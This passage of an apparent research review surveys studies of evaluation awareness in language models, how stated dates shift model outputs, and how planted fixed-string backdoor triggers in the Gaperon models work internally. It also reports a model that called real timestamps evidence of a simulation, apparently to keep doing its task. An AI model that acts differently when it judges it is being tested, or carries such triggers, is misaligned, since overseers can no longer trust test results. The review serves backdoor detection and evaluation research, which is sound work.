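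The study therefore resolves the objection about how probes are built, but not the one about how they are tested. The natural next step would be to run the matched-pair probe on Devbunova's four sets, where a probe can't get the right answer by relying on format.

### What the readings predict about a model's output

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether prompts that score as test-like on the probe lead a model to write about being tested. They collected three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of that awareness). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0.

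The rank correlation between probe score and judge score never exceeded 0.19 in size. In four of the six models, it was no higher than for random directions. This is partly because there was so little to predict. Only about 5.3% of Qwen3-32B's outputs scored above 0, and even a probe that ranked every one of them ahead of all the others would reach a correlation of only about

√(3 × 0.053 × 0.947) ≈ 0.39

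The actual figure for that model was 0.188, compared with 0.134 for a random direction. The link is weak, but the correlation could not have been close to 1.

Under a looser scoring rule, with a scale from 0 to 100 and fewer instructions, the judge gave a positive score to 57–67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models, compared with 3–6% under the stricter rule. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that only the looser rule had scored highly, and just four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the rest were about staying in a role or following instructions. The correlation with the probe was also weak under the looser rule.

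Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average judge score above the unsteered model's by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. This is only modest evidence about what the direction means, because a direction built from phrases about AI evaluators could make a model write about evaluators without changing any estimate of its own situation.

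Nayan and colleagues studied what models do as well as what they write. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once, the success rate of harmful requests changed by about 7.5 percentage points, while matched random directions had no such effect. The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation". The usual worry is the reverse, that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

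Models didn't respond to explicit statements in the prompt as expected either. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 12.2% when the models were told that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response. If the models were switching between test and deployment behaviour, these two statements should have had different effects. Both may make a model more cautious.

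### Model size and training

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that the signal grows with model size according to a power law. They studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using the simple contrastive pairs and the SAD prompts. They measured the signal as |AUROC − 0.5|, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which ranks prompts backwards, counted as much as one with an AUROC of 0.7. This measure can't exceed 0.5, so the power-law growth can't continue indefinitely.

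The study covered few model sizes in most families. It left out the Qwen models, whose results didn't rise with size, citing reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark data. The result for GPT-OSS-20B also depended heavily on the chat template, the standard markers placed around a conversation.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test with more model sizes per family and included Qwen. Depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column gives the model's accuracy when asked to classify the prompts itself.

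| Model | Probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
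| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

The signal weakens with size in Gemma and follows no clear trend in Qwen. A 1-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC, although it was near chance when asked. Two checks gave no sign that the models had memorised the SAD prompts, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

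In Qwen 2.5 14B, Manek's direction reaches an AUROC of 0.754 at a depth of 0.021, which is the first of 48 layers. Manek read the activations before that layer's attention, where a token's vector depends only on the token itself. The two halves of each training pair end in the letters A and B, so the direction is apparently just the difference between the vectors for those letters. If so, an AUROC in the 0.70s on this dataset is very weak evidence that a model represents being tested. Manek cautiously suggests a different explanation, that larger models represent the distinction between testing and deployment more abstractly, which makes it readable earlier.

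Training seems to affect what models report more than size does. In tests of 37 open models, Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the AUROC of a model's own answers, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best score was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Heidari and colleagues found that the probe could already separate MASK from WildChat in the base versions of Olmo 3, that supervised fine-tuning strengthened the separation, and that the direction hardly changed in later training. The declarative year also settled during supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2.

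All of these models are much smaller than the largest in use. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being evaluated. Results from small open models may therefore be of little use for judging how well the strongest models recognise tests.

### "I am deployed" or "this looks like a chat message"

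Most of these probes seem to detect something closer to "this looks like a chat message" than to "I am deployed", and Devbunova's usual probe clearly does. The probes trained on questions with lettered answers are harder to interpret, but they separate SAD prompts about as well when those questions have nothing to do with testing. The matched-pair probe is the most likely to detect "I am deployed", because the texts in each pair differ only in their description of who is talking, but it may detect only whether the text mentions users or evaluators.

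The distinction matters for a backdoor with a deployment condition, because the two signals would switch it on for different prompts:

| Prompt | Trigger based on chat format | Trigger based on real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Off | Off |
| Test written as a casual message | On | Off |
| Real request in a rigid template | Off | On |
| Ordinary chat message | On | On |

If the trigger depended on chat format, "deployment-triggered" would be the wrong name for it. Testers would see the planted behaviour whenever they typed a casual message, and it would be absent from much real automated work, such as sorting a company's email.

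A trigger based on real use would have to combine several clues and give the same result when the layout changed. It would also make mistakes, because some test prompts are identical to real requests. Nobody has shown that the open models studied here contain a signal this general, although fine-tuning a backdoor into a model could strengthen one. The four kinds of prompt in the table would help distinguish a trigger based on real use from one based on layout, but only if the casual tests contain some evidence that they are tests. Otherwise, a model that correctly estimated its situation would treat them as real requests.

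## What ordinary models do when the stated date changes

Almost any change to a prompt alters some of a model's answers. A model that behaves differently when its system prompt gives the year as 2027 instead of 2026 may therefore have a backdoor, or it may only be showing this ordinary variation. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how much models with no known backdoor vary with the date. Two studies from 2026 measured this, and both found that changing the date changes many individual answers but has no consistent effect on how well models perform, at least for dates near the present.

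### How a date gets into the prompt

Before a chat model receives a conversation, a piece of code called a chat template combines the messages into one text and marks who is speaking. Many templates also add a date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six open models. All six insert a date, and five read it from the computer's clock each time they format a request. The Llama 3.2 template, for example, writes "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and puts today's date on the next line.

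Llama 3.1's chat template inserts the date 26 July 2024 unless the software running the model supplies another, so someone testing the model in 2026 may be giving it a date two years old. The Granite and Mistral templates put the date in a default system message, so the date disappears if the operator replaces that message. Providers can also add a date on their own servers, as *Dating the Model* found for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.

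Testers rarely record the date stated in a model's prompt. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default or saves it as a separate item in its results. They also read 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. Thirteen of the papers name the type of GPU, but none gives the date. In one public leaderboard's logs, a 27 September 2024 test of Llama 3.2 contained the date 26 July 2024. If a tested model later turned out to have a date trigger, it would often be hard to work out which dates the tests had covered.

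### Scores on every day of 2024

*Dating the Model* tested nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The system prompt gave each date in 2024 in turn, while everything else stayed the same. Repeating a run with the same date produced identical output, so any difference in output between dates came from the date. None of the questions had an answer that depended on the date, according to a check by GPT-OSS-120B, one of the nine models.

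The table shows the difference in score between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Task | Average over nine models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.81 | 7.32 |

These figures compare the best of 366 dates with the worst, so they are much larger than the typical effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the difference is 2.11 points. But the standard deviation across dates is only 0.78% of the model's average accuracy, and with an accuracy of about 67%, that is

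0.0078 × 67 ≈ 0.5 points

Some of the test sets are also small. GPQA has 198 questions, so the largest difference there amounts to 12 questions.

No date was good or bad for models in general. When the researchers compared two models on the same questions, or one model on two sets of questions, the scores were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across the 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, the median correlation between accuracy and how late in the year the date fell was 0.02, but individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. With 366 dates, a correlation of 0.53 is unlikely to arise by chance, unless neighbouring dates have very similar effects. A gradual trend in one model's scores is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

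The answers that change with the stated date are mostly low-confidence ones. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same across all dates and 42% to answers that changed. Prompting it to reason step by step made its scores vary more, because a small difference in an early word can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Other irrelevant changes have effects of a similar size. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, using six wordings of the system prompt caused as much relative variation in accuracy as changing the date did (0.78%). Reordering the answer options caused 0.75%, and changing the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) caused 0.61%. *Dating the Model* emphasises that the date had a larger effect than batch size, numerical precision or hardware, but the differences are small, and the hardware figure comes from only three types of GPU.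 Changing the user's location in the system prompt also had about as large an effect as changing the date.

The effect also appears in a closed model, GPT-5.1. Its score on GPQA varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025, although running each test twice on the same day gave the same score.

### Answers that change while the score does not

A model's score can hide most of the changes, because some answers become wrong while others become right. Zahran and colleagues therefore counted the changes themselves, which they call churn. Suppose that b answers go from right to wrong between two dates, c answers go from wrong to right, and there are n questions. Then

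churn = (b + c) / n

change in accuracy = |b − c| / n

If 4 of 96 answers become wrong and 3 become right, the churn is 7.3%, but accuracy changes by only about 1 point.

The experiment measured churn in six models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with 96 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. It used a baseline date in summer 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. The median churn across the 24 combinations was 6.6%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.3 points. Average churn ranged from 2.7% for Mistral to 15.9% for SmolLM3.

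Moving the stated date by one day switched 4.3% of answers between correct and incorrect. Changing only the batch size did the same to 4.2%.

The wording changed far more often. Depending on the model, 38% to 81% of final answers differed in at least one character between two stated dates. Checking whether a suspect model's text is identical on both dates is therefore an almost useless test for a date trigger, because ordinary models routinely fail it.

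### A sweep of 1,096 dates

To find the dates with the largest effects, Zahran and colleagues compared every date from 2024 to 2026 with the baseline. For each of 32 prompts, they took the model's own answer under the baseline date and calculated how probable each next token was under both dates. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

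P(x) is the probability of token x under the baseline date, and Q(x) is its probability under the other date. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the baseline date and 0.5 each under the other, the divergence is about 0.02.

The total for a date d is a weighted sum over up to 128 positions in the answer:

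D(d) = Σ wₜ KL(Pₜ‖Qₜ), with wₜ proportional to 1.1⁻ᵗ

The weights halve about every seven tokens, so the start of the answer counts most. Zahran and colleagues then averaged over prompts.

D should be zero for the baseline date, but computers round numbers slightly differently when they process prompts in batches, so even the baseline gets a small positive value, called the noise floor. The table shows how many times larger than the noise floor D was for the most divergent date, with the range over the four benchmarks.

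| Model | Largest divergence ÷ noise floor |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23–60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5–39 |
| Mistral-24B | 3.3–14 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.4–4.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 1.8–3.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.1–1.3 |

SmolLM3's churn was the highest, but it was barely above the noise floor. The model's long reasoning can amplify tiny differences, so high churn doesn't mean that a model responds strongly to the date.

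Different parts of the date mattered in different models. In the two Llama models, the month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in the logarithm of the divergence, and the year only 3% to 11%. Dates in January changed Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as the median date did. The year explained 83% to 95% of the variation in Mistral and 44% to 67% in gpt-oss.

If a model responded mainly to the time between two dates, the year should matter most in a three-year range. The Llama results don't fit this and suggest that the models respond partly to the name of the month. Zahran and colleagues can't tell whether the largest effects come from closeness to the December 2023 cutoff printed in the prompt or from distance from the July baseline, since January is both near the cutoff and the month furthest from July. The results for Mistral and gpt-oss are similarly ambiguous, because the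 year with the largest effect was 2024, the furthest from their 2026 baseline. Repeating the sweep with another baseline would help separate the explanations.

### Testing the changes in accuracy

A large divergence doesn't necessarily make answers worse. Zahran and colleagues took the six most divergent dates for each combination of model and benchmark and compared accuracy with the baseline, using an exact McNemar test. The test ignores answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the date has no overall effect on accuracy, each answer that changed is equally likely to have become right or wrong, like a coin toss. With m = b + c changed answers, the two-sided p-value is

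p = 2 × Σ C(m, k) / 2ᵐ, for k from the larger of b and c up to m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m answers. For example, Llama-3.2-3B lost 6.2 points on MMLU on 15 December 2024, with 8 answers becoming wrong and 2 becoming right. This gives

p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 ≈ 0.109

so an imbalance this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

A few of the 144 p-values could be low by chance, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.00035. None of the p-values was below even the uncorrected threshold. Of 192 further tests on random dates, two had p-values below 0.05, and one of those showed an improvement.

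The tests could easily have missed a moderate effect, however. Even if every changed answer had gone from right to wrong, 13 of them, or 13.5% of the questions, would have been needed to pass the corrected threshold. The largest loss was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions. It came mostly from answers the model never finished, which rose from 28 to 42 out of 96.

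### Accidental triggers in distant years

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million date strings for those that would change each model's output most. The strings covered years from 0000 to 9999 and included some impossible dates, such as 31 February. Only the two Llama models had losses that stayed significant after correction, and these were far larger than any loss for dates near the present.

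| Model and task | Stated date | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 25 Feb 1941 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 28 Sep 1963 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 17 Jan 3846 | 36.5 |

The models had mostly started refusing to answer. Of the 41 answers checked that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong only when the stated date was in 1963, 25 were refusals. Six of those refusals mentioned the date or the cutoff, and most of the others were generic.

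The cutoff line in the prompt caused part of the drop in scores. When Zahran and colleagues changed the cutoff to 1900, so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, Llama-3.2-3B's drop shrank to zero on MMLU and to 5.2 points on IFEval. But changing the cutoff to 3000 also reduced the drops, to 7.3 and 12.5 points, although the stated dates still came before it. The order of the two dates therefore explains only part of the effect.

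For Llama-3.1-8B, the exact date mattered much more than the year. The date 17 January 3846 lowered its MMLU score by 36.5 points, but with 14 July 3846 it scored slightly above baseline. Across about 50 tested years from 0001 to 9999, all with the day set to 14 July, its scores on MMLU and GSM8K never fell by more than 5.2 points.

Llama-3.1-8B therefore has something like a fixed-string trigger for refusals, although there is no sign that anyone planted it. Llama-3.2-3B's behaviour on IFEval looks more like a condition on the year. With the day again set to 14 July, it lost between 5 and 21 points for years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. A model with no known backdoor can thus show a fairly clear boundary in time.

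Zahran and colleagues also compared activations at the last token of the prompt for the baseline and 12 dates from the search. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. It stayed near 1 through the first half of the layers and fell only in the last ones, to about 0.70 for Llama-3.2-3B on IFEval. The earlier layers may still contain information about the date, because a signal along one direction can be strong enough to control a model's output while barely changing the cosine similarity of vectors with thousands of numbers.

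### How a planted switch should differ

These results suggest what to look for in a model that might have a date trigger, although neither study tested a model with a known one. For a backdoor that switches on in a particular year, the differences from ordinary drift should look roughly like this:

| | Ordinary drift | Planted year condition |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Uncertain answers on many kinds of task | One kind of behaviour |
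| Direction | Some answers improve and others get worse | The same on nearly all affected prompts |
| When | Even between neighbouring days | At one boundary |
| Date format | May depend on the exact wording | The same in every format, if the model learned the year and not a string |

Suppose a planted behaviour appears on 1 of 100 prompts when the stated date is in 2026 and on 90 of them when it is in 2027. At least 89 prompts have changed in the same direction, whereas ordinary drift would change the correctness of about 7 answers in 100, some in each direction. A tester would hardly need statistics to tell the two apart, but a trigger that worked only occasionally would be much harder to separate from drift.

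No single row of the table is enough to identify a backdoor. Llama-3.2-3B is an ordinary model, but its refusals are one kind of behaviour, mostly go in one direction and have a boundary in time. A useful check is to run the same dates on a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If that copy has the same boundary, the training probably didn't create it. Removing the cutoff line from the prompt would show whether the model is only reacting to a conflict between two dates.

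A backdoor may respond to only one way of writing the year, so inconsistent behaviour across date formats doesn't show that a model is safe. Consistent behaviour across formats is evidence that the trigger depends on the year's meaning.

The tester also has to measure the behaviour that the backdoor changes. A backdoor that made a model recommend a certain company's products might have no effect on its maths scores. The sweeps of every date included no dates after 2026, so they would not have triggered a backdoor that becomes active in 2027.

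A sweep of stated dates also mainly tests the declarative current year, since the associative year often barely changes with the system prompt. Finding no change in a sweep is therefore much weaker evidence against a backdoor that relies on the associative year or on unfamiliar news than against one that relies on the stated date. This is an inference from the experiments on tense, as neither date study measured which notion of the year its models used.

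### When a model rejects the true date

A date sweep assumes that the model accepts the date it is given, but some models have rejected it. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 the day before Google released it on 18 November 2025. The model's pre-training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of tricking it. It accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

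This is an anecdote about one person's conversation, and the news reports all describe the same episode. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post based on informal experiments, reports that Gemini 3 often concluded that it was in an evaluation when it wasn't, and that everything around it was fabricated. A model that mistakes the true date for a trick could easily reach that conclusion. But these observations don't show how often the date was the reason. Measuring that would require changing only the date in the prompt.

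There is more systematic evidence that a newer model still treats the true date as suspicious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They asked the model whether a software developer it had encountered during a cybersecurity exercise was a real person. The developer was real, but it often answered that the developer was simulated. The researchers listed the invalid arguments in its answers and counted how many answers contained each one.

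One argument, which appeared in 12% of responses, was that the computer's clock or other timestamps gave the year as 2026. In one example, Mythos 5 called such timestamps "future-dated" and took them as evidence that the whole environment was synthetic. Anthropic deployed the model in June 2026, so a real environment would also have shown that year.

In another 1% of responses, the argument was that independent sources agreed on the date. These percentages are not shares of all the reasons Mythos 5 gave, since one response can contain several arguments. Agreement between sources is actually evidence against a simulation, as Bayes' rule shows:

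odds of simulation after seeing agreement = earlier odds × P(agreement | simulated) / P(agreement | real)

Real sources nearly always agree on the date. Simulated sources can't agree much more often, so seeing agreement can't make a simulation noticeably more likely. If simulated sources would agree 80% of the time, seeing agreement should lower the odds of a simulation by about a fifth.

The figures also don't show that the date caused Mythos 5 to believe it was in a simulation. They come from answers to a direct question, and a model can settle on an answer for one reason and then give others. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue with its task, in which case the date may have been more of an excuse than a cause. They found that the relative frequencies of the invalid arguments were often similar in two other Claude models, Opus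 4.8 and Opus 5, although the absolute rates differed. The problem is probably not limited to Mythos 5, then, but the study doesn't measure how often it occurs across newer models in everyday use.

Stating a false future date might satisfy a backdoor's year condition but also make the model more likely to treat the prompt as a test. If the backdoor also required signs of real use, the false date could keep it from triggering, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the year had no effect. Running a test-versus-deployment probe on the same prompts at each stated date could reveal this shift in how the model treats the prompt. A probe that responds only to layout would probably miss it, because changing the date barely alters the layout.

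## How fixed-string triggers work inside a model

The research on dates, unfamiliar events and deployment mostly concerns models with no known backdoor. The most detailed evidence on a working backdoor comes from three 2026 studies of the Gaperon models. They trace a fixed-string trigger from the prompt to the change in output, but they seem to disagree about whether the trigger relies on the same components the model normally uses for language.

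Besides the Latin phrase that switches English to French, Gaperon has a second three-word phrase that switches English to German. It appeared in as many training samples as the French one, and each model saw each sample only once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Even so, the phrase switches the largest model to German 99.0% of the time, almost as often as the Latin phrase switches it to French. Kulumba and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of the training text was German, so the French trigger is easier to study.

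### A looser match than the exact string

Every French training sample contained the same nine trigger tokens in the same order, but the model also learned to respond when the trigger's three words were rearranged. Kulumba and colleagues tested all six word orders in the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the tokens within each word in order. The original phrase worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other orders worked 96% to 97% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time.

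Shuffling all nine tokens across word boundaries weakened the trigger much more. The model then favoured French words over English ones on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. The trigger is therefore closer to "these three words, in almost any order" than to one exact string, which testing only the original phrase wouldn't reveal.

### From nine tokens to one position

In these tests the phrase came at the end of the prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the phrase's last token. Attention has to bring information about the other eight tokens to that position. To find out in which layers this happens, Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase and then restored the correct activation at the last position only, one layer at a time.

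They number the layers from 0 to 31. Restoring only the last token's activation at layer 0 had almost no effect, because that token alone isn't the trigger. The effect rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, and they conclude that the model combines the phrase's tokens in layers 3 to 7. Restoring the activations at all nine positions brought back nearly the whole effect from layer 0 onward.

Many attention heads contribute to this step. The strongest head accounts for about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that this may explain why word order matters so little, though they didn't test it directly. If different heads each contribute information about one word, the residual stream adds up their contributions, and the sum is the same whatever order the words come in.

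In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They replaced the real trigger phrase with fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. This is a good control because the model still receives three odd Latin words.

In nearly every case, the trigger information gathered at the last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the 24B model, this took the first four to seven layers. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, where the information first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

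The layer at which the model appears to recognise the phrase depends on how researchers corrupt it. Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they corrupted the phrase with random noise, but 47% when they used common English words. The noise also caused gibberish in six of the ten outputs they read. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, so we can be fairly confident that the model recognises the phrase early, but not about the precise layer.

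### A signal that French probes do not read

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of matching English and French sentences to follow the signal through the middle of the network. The probes classified natural French as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they assigned French a probability near zero from layer 17 to layer 26, although the model was about to write French. The probability returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer.

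The signal must still have been present in those layers. When the researchers replaced the activation at the last position with one from a corrupted run, the switch to French disappeared, regardless of the layer. When the corrupted run used English words, the replacement removed about 95% of the effect.

This test reveals little about the final layers. The model predicts the next word from the last position, so replacing everything there just before the output has to change the prediction. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later layers could still have recovered the signal from the trigger words, but evidently didn't recover enough of it to produce French.

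Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction. The evidence for this is weaker because they calculated the French direction by averaging the differences between French and English sentences, and after layer 5 the individual differences no longer agreed well. They acknowledge that the direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see.

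A right angle wouldn't be surprising anyway. The typical size of the cosine between two random directions in a space of d dimensions is

1/√d = 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016

so almost any two unrelated directions in this model are nearly orthogonal. The probes also had only 60 training sentences for 4,096 numbers. Many different probes would fit those sentences perfectly, and some of the others might have detected the signal. The safer conclusion is that a reasonable probe for French failed across ten layers while the signal that would produce French was passing through them.

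### Where the trigger meets ordinary French

The final layer's MLP turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. According to Kulumba and colleagues, it processes the trigger signal and natural French the same way. Attention in layer 17 accounts for another 22% of the effect, but this share varied a lot between prompts, and switching that attention off didn't reliably stop the trigger.

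Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads in two ways to look for the same kind of sharing. To find "trigger heads", they gave the model a fake trigger phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real one, and measured how much more probable the first token of a French continuation became. To find "language heads", they left out the trigger and replaced each head's output on prompts with English text with its average output on prompts with French text.

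They took the top ten heads from each ranking and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items that are on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = k / (20 − k)

Here k is the number of heads that appear on both lists. Across the three model sizes and two triggers, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German.

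Chance doesn't explain this overlap. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. That baseline is somewhat low, because it treats all heads as equally likely to rank highly. But if only 100 heads were serious candidates, two random lists drawn from them would still share only one head on average.

The overlap is harder to interpret because both rankings measure the effect on the same French token, so both favour heads that help produce French, whatever caused the model to switch. The three heads that stood out in both rankings for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. This is good evidence that the two routes meet near the end of the model, but it is little evidence about the earlier layers.

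Another comparison weakens the case for shared heads in French. Lasnier and colleagues compared the most strongly shared head's average output after the trigger with its average output after natural French text. In the 8B model, the cosine similarity was 0.37, so the outputs were related but far from identical. Across all models and both languages, the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads and measured how well the model predicted the continuation. Predictions of German text got worse, but predictions of French barely changed in the 8B and 24B models. They think these models have redundant pathways for French because they were trained on so much of it. This is plausible, but it leaves little evidence that the switch to French depends on the shared heads in the larger models.

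The trigger may be able to reuse existing mechanisms because models handle language and content partly separately. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that switch language by accident, describes one process that maintains the target language and another that represents meaning. A trigger that acted mainly on the first process could change the language without changing the topic.

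### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The translation requests are an important control, because a feature also active on them might only indicate that the model was about to write French.

They scored how well each feature detected the trigger with

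F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the feature's activations that came from triggered prompts, and R is the share of triggered prompts that activated the feature. A perfect detector scores 1. To test whether the features controlled the output, they then added a feature on prompts without the trigger and removed up to ten features on prompts with it. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. The figures in a row sometimes come from different autoencoders.

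| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Switched language when a feature was added | Fall in switching when features were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
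| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contained nearly perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream had much effect on the output. In the most successful French case, removing the selected features cut the switching rate from 82% to 3%. Removing a single feature was almost as effective, lowering the rate by 67 percentage points for French and 90 for German.

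The results at the last layer are very different. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them, so

F1 = 2(0.19 × 0.95) / (0.19 + 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Adding any of the selected features at this layer made the model switch to French on at most 3% of prompts, and removing them all didn't reduce the switching. Antoun and colleagues think these features reflect ordinary French output. The switch to French is apparently determined before this layer.

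Removing features stopped the model from switching to German, but adding them didn't cause the switch. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German for one feature to be enough. But an autoencoder trained without any triggered text had a feature that made the model respond in German to 93% of prompts. One feature can therefore be enough, which suggests that the features carrying the trigger signal aren't simply features for the German language.

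In one of the layer-15 autoencoders, the same residual-stream feature was the best detector of both triggers, so it can't by itself determine which language the model uses. It seems to represent something closer to "one of the planted phrases has appeared" than to "French".

Larger models also seem to use more of the same components for both triggers. At a detection threshold of 0.8, Antoun and colleagues found no features that detected both triggers in the 1B model, but found some in 13 of 27 eligible layers in the 8B model. Lasnier and colleagues found that the overlap between the attention heads for the French and German triggers rose from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B.

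### Shared components and a separate direction

Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger reuses ordinary language components, while Kulumba and colleagues found a signal that ordinary language probes can't detect. These findings are compatible because a component can respond to more than one direction.

Suppose an activation had just two numbers. Natural French text adds (3, 0) and the trigger adds (0, 3). A probe that reads only the first number gets 3 from the French text and 0 from the trigger. A later component that adds the two numbers gets 3 in both cases, so it produces French. Both inputs use this component even though their signals are at right angles.

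The locations mostly fit this account. The probes fail from layer 17 to layer 26, and the three prominent shared heads come just after, in layers 27 and 30, followed by the final MLP. Most likely, the model recognizes the trigger in a separate stage and carries a separate signal for it through the middle layers, then uses the components that normally produce French.

When Kulumba and colleagues patched each attention layer as a whole, layer 17 contributed clearly, but the later layers with the shared heads did not. This differs from the results of Lasnier and colleagues, possibly because the two studies corrupted the phrase differently and used different scores. The results partly agree on layer 17, since one of its heads was prominent for both triggers in the rankings by Lasnier and colleagues.

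Antoun and colleagues also found some evidence that the separation is incomplete. When they removed features at layer 26 that an autoencoder had learned without seeing the trigger phrases, switching to French fell from 75% to 39%. Part of the signal at that layer therefore appears to pass through features that also occur in other text, although this doesn't show that they are French-language features.

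### What a probe for a familiar concept can miss

An investigator who doesn't know the trigger might look for the planted behaviour instead. For Gaperon, this would mean running a French probe on English prompts to look for unexpected French in the activations. On a triggered prompt, the probes used by Kulumba and colleagues would not have detected French in layers 17 to 26. They would have detected it at the last layer, but by then the investigator could read the model's output.

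Failing to find a planted behaviour with a probe in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model won't produce it. The same problem could affect probes for deception or harmful intent, although nobody has shown this with Gaperon's triggers.

Antoun and colleagues could read the signal because they had examples of triggered prompts and could look for whatever set them apart. Features at layer 15 separated these prompts from the controls almost perfectly, just before a ten-layer stretch where the French probe failed. Even the autoencoders trained without triggered text contained good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers still needed the trigger phrases to find those detectors among thousands of features.

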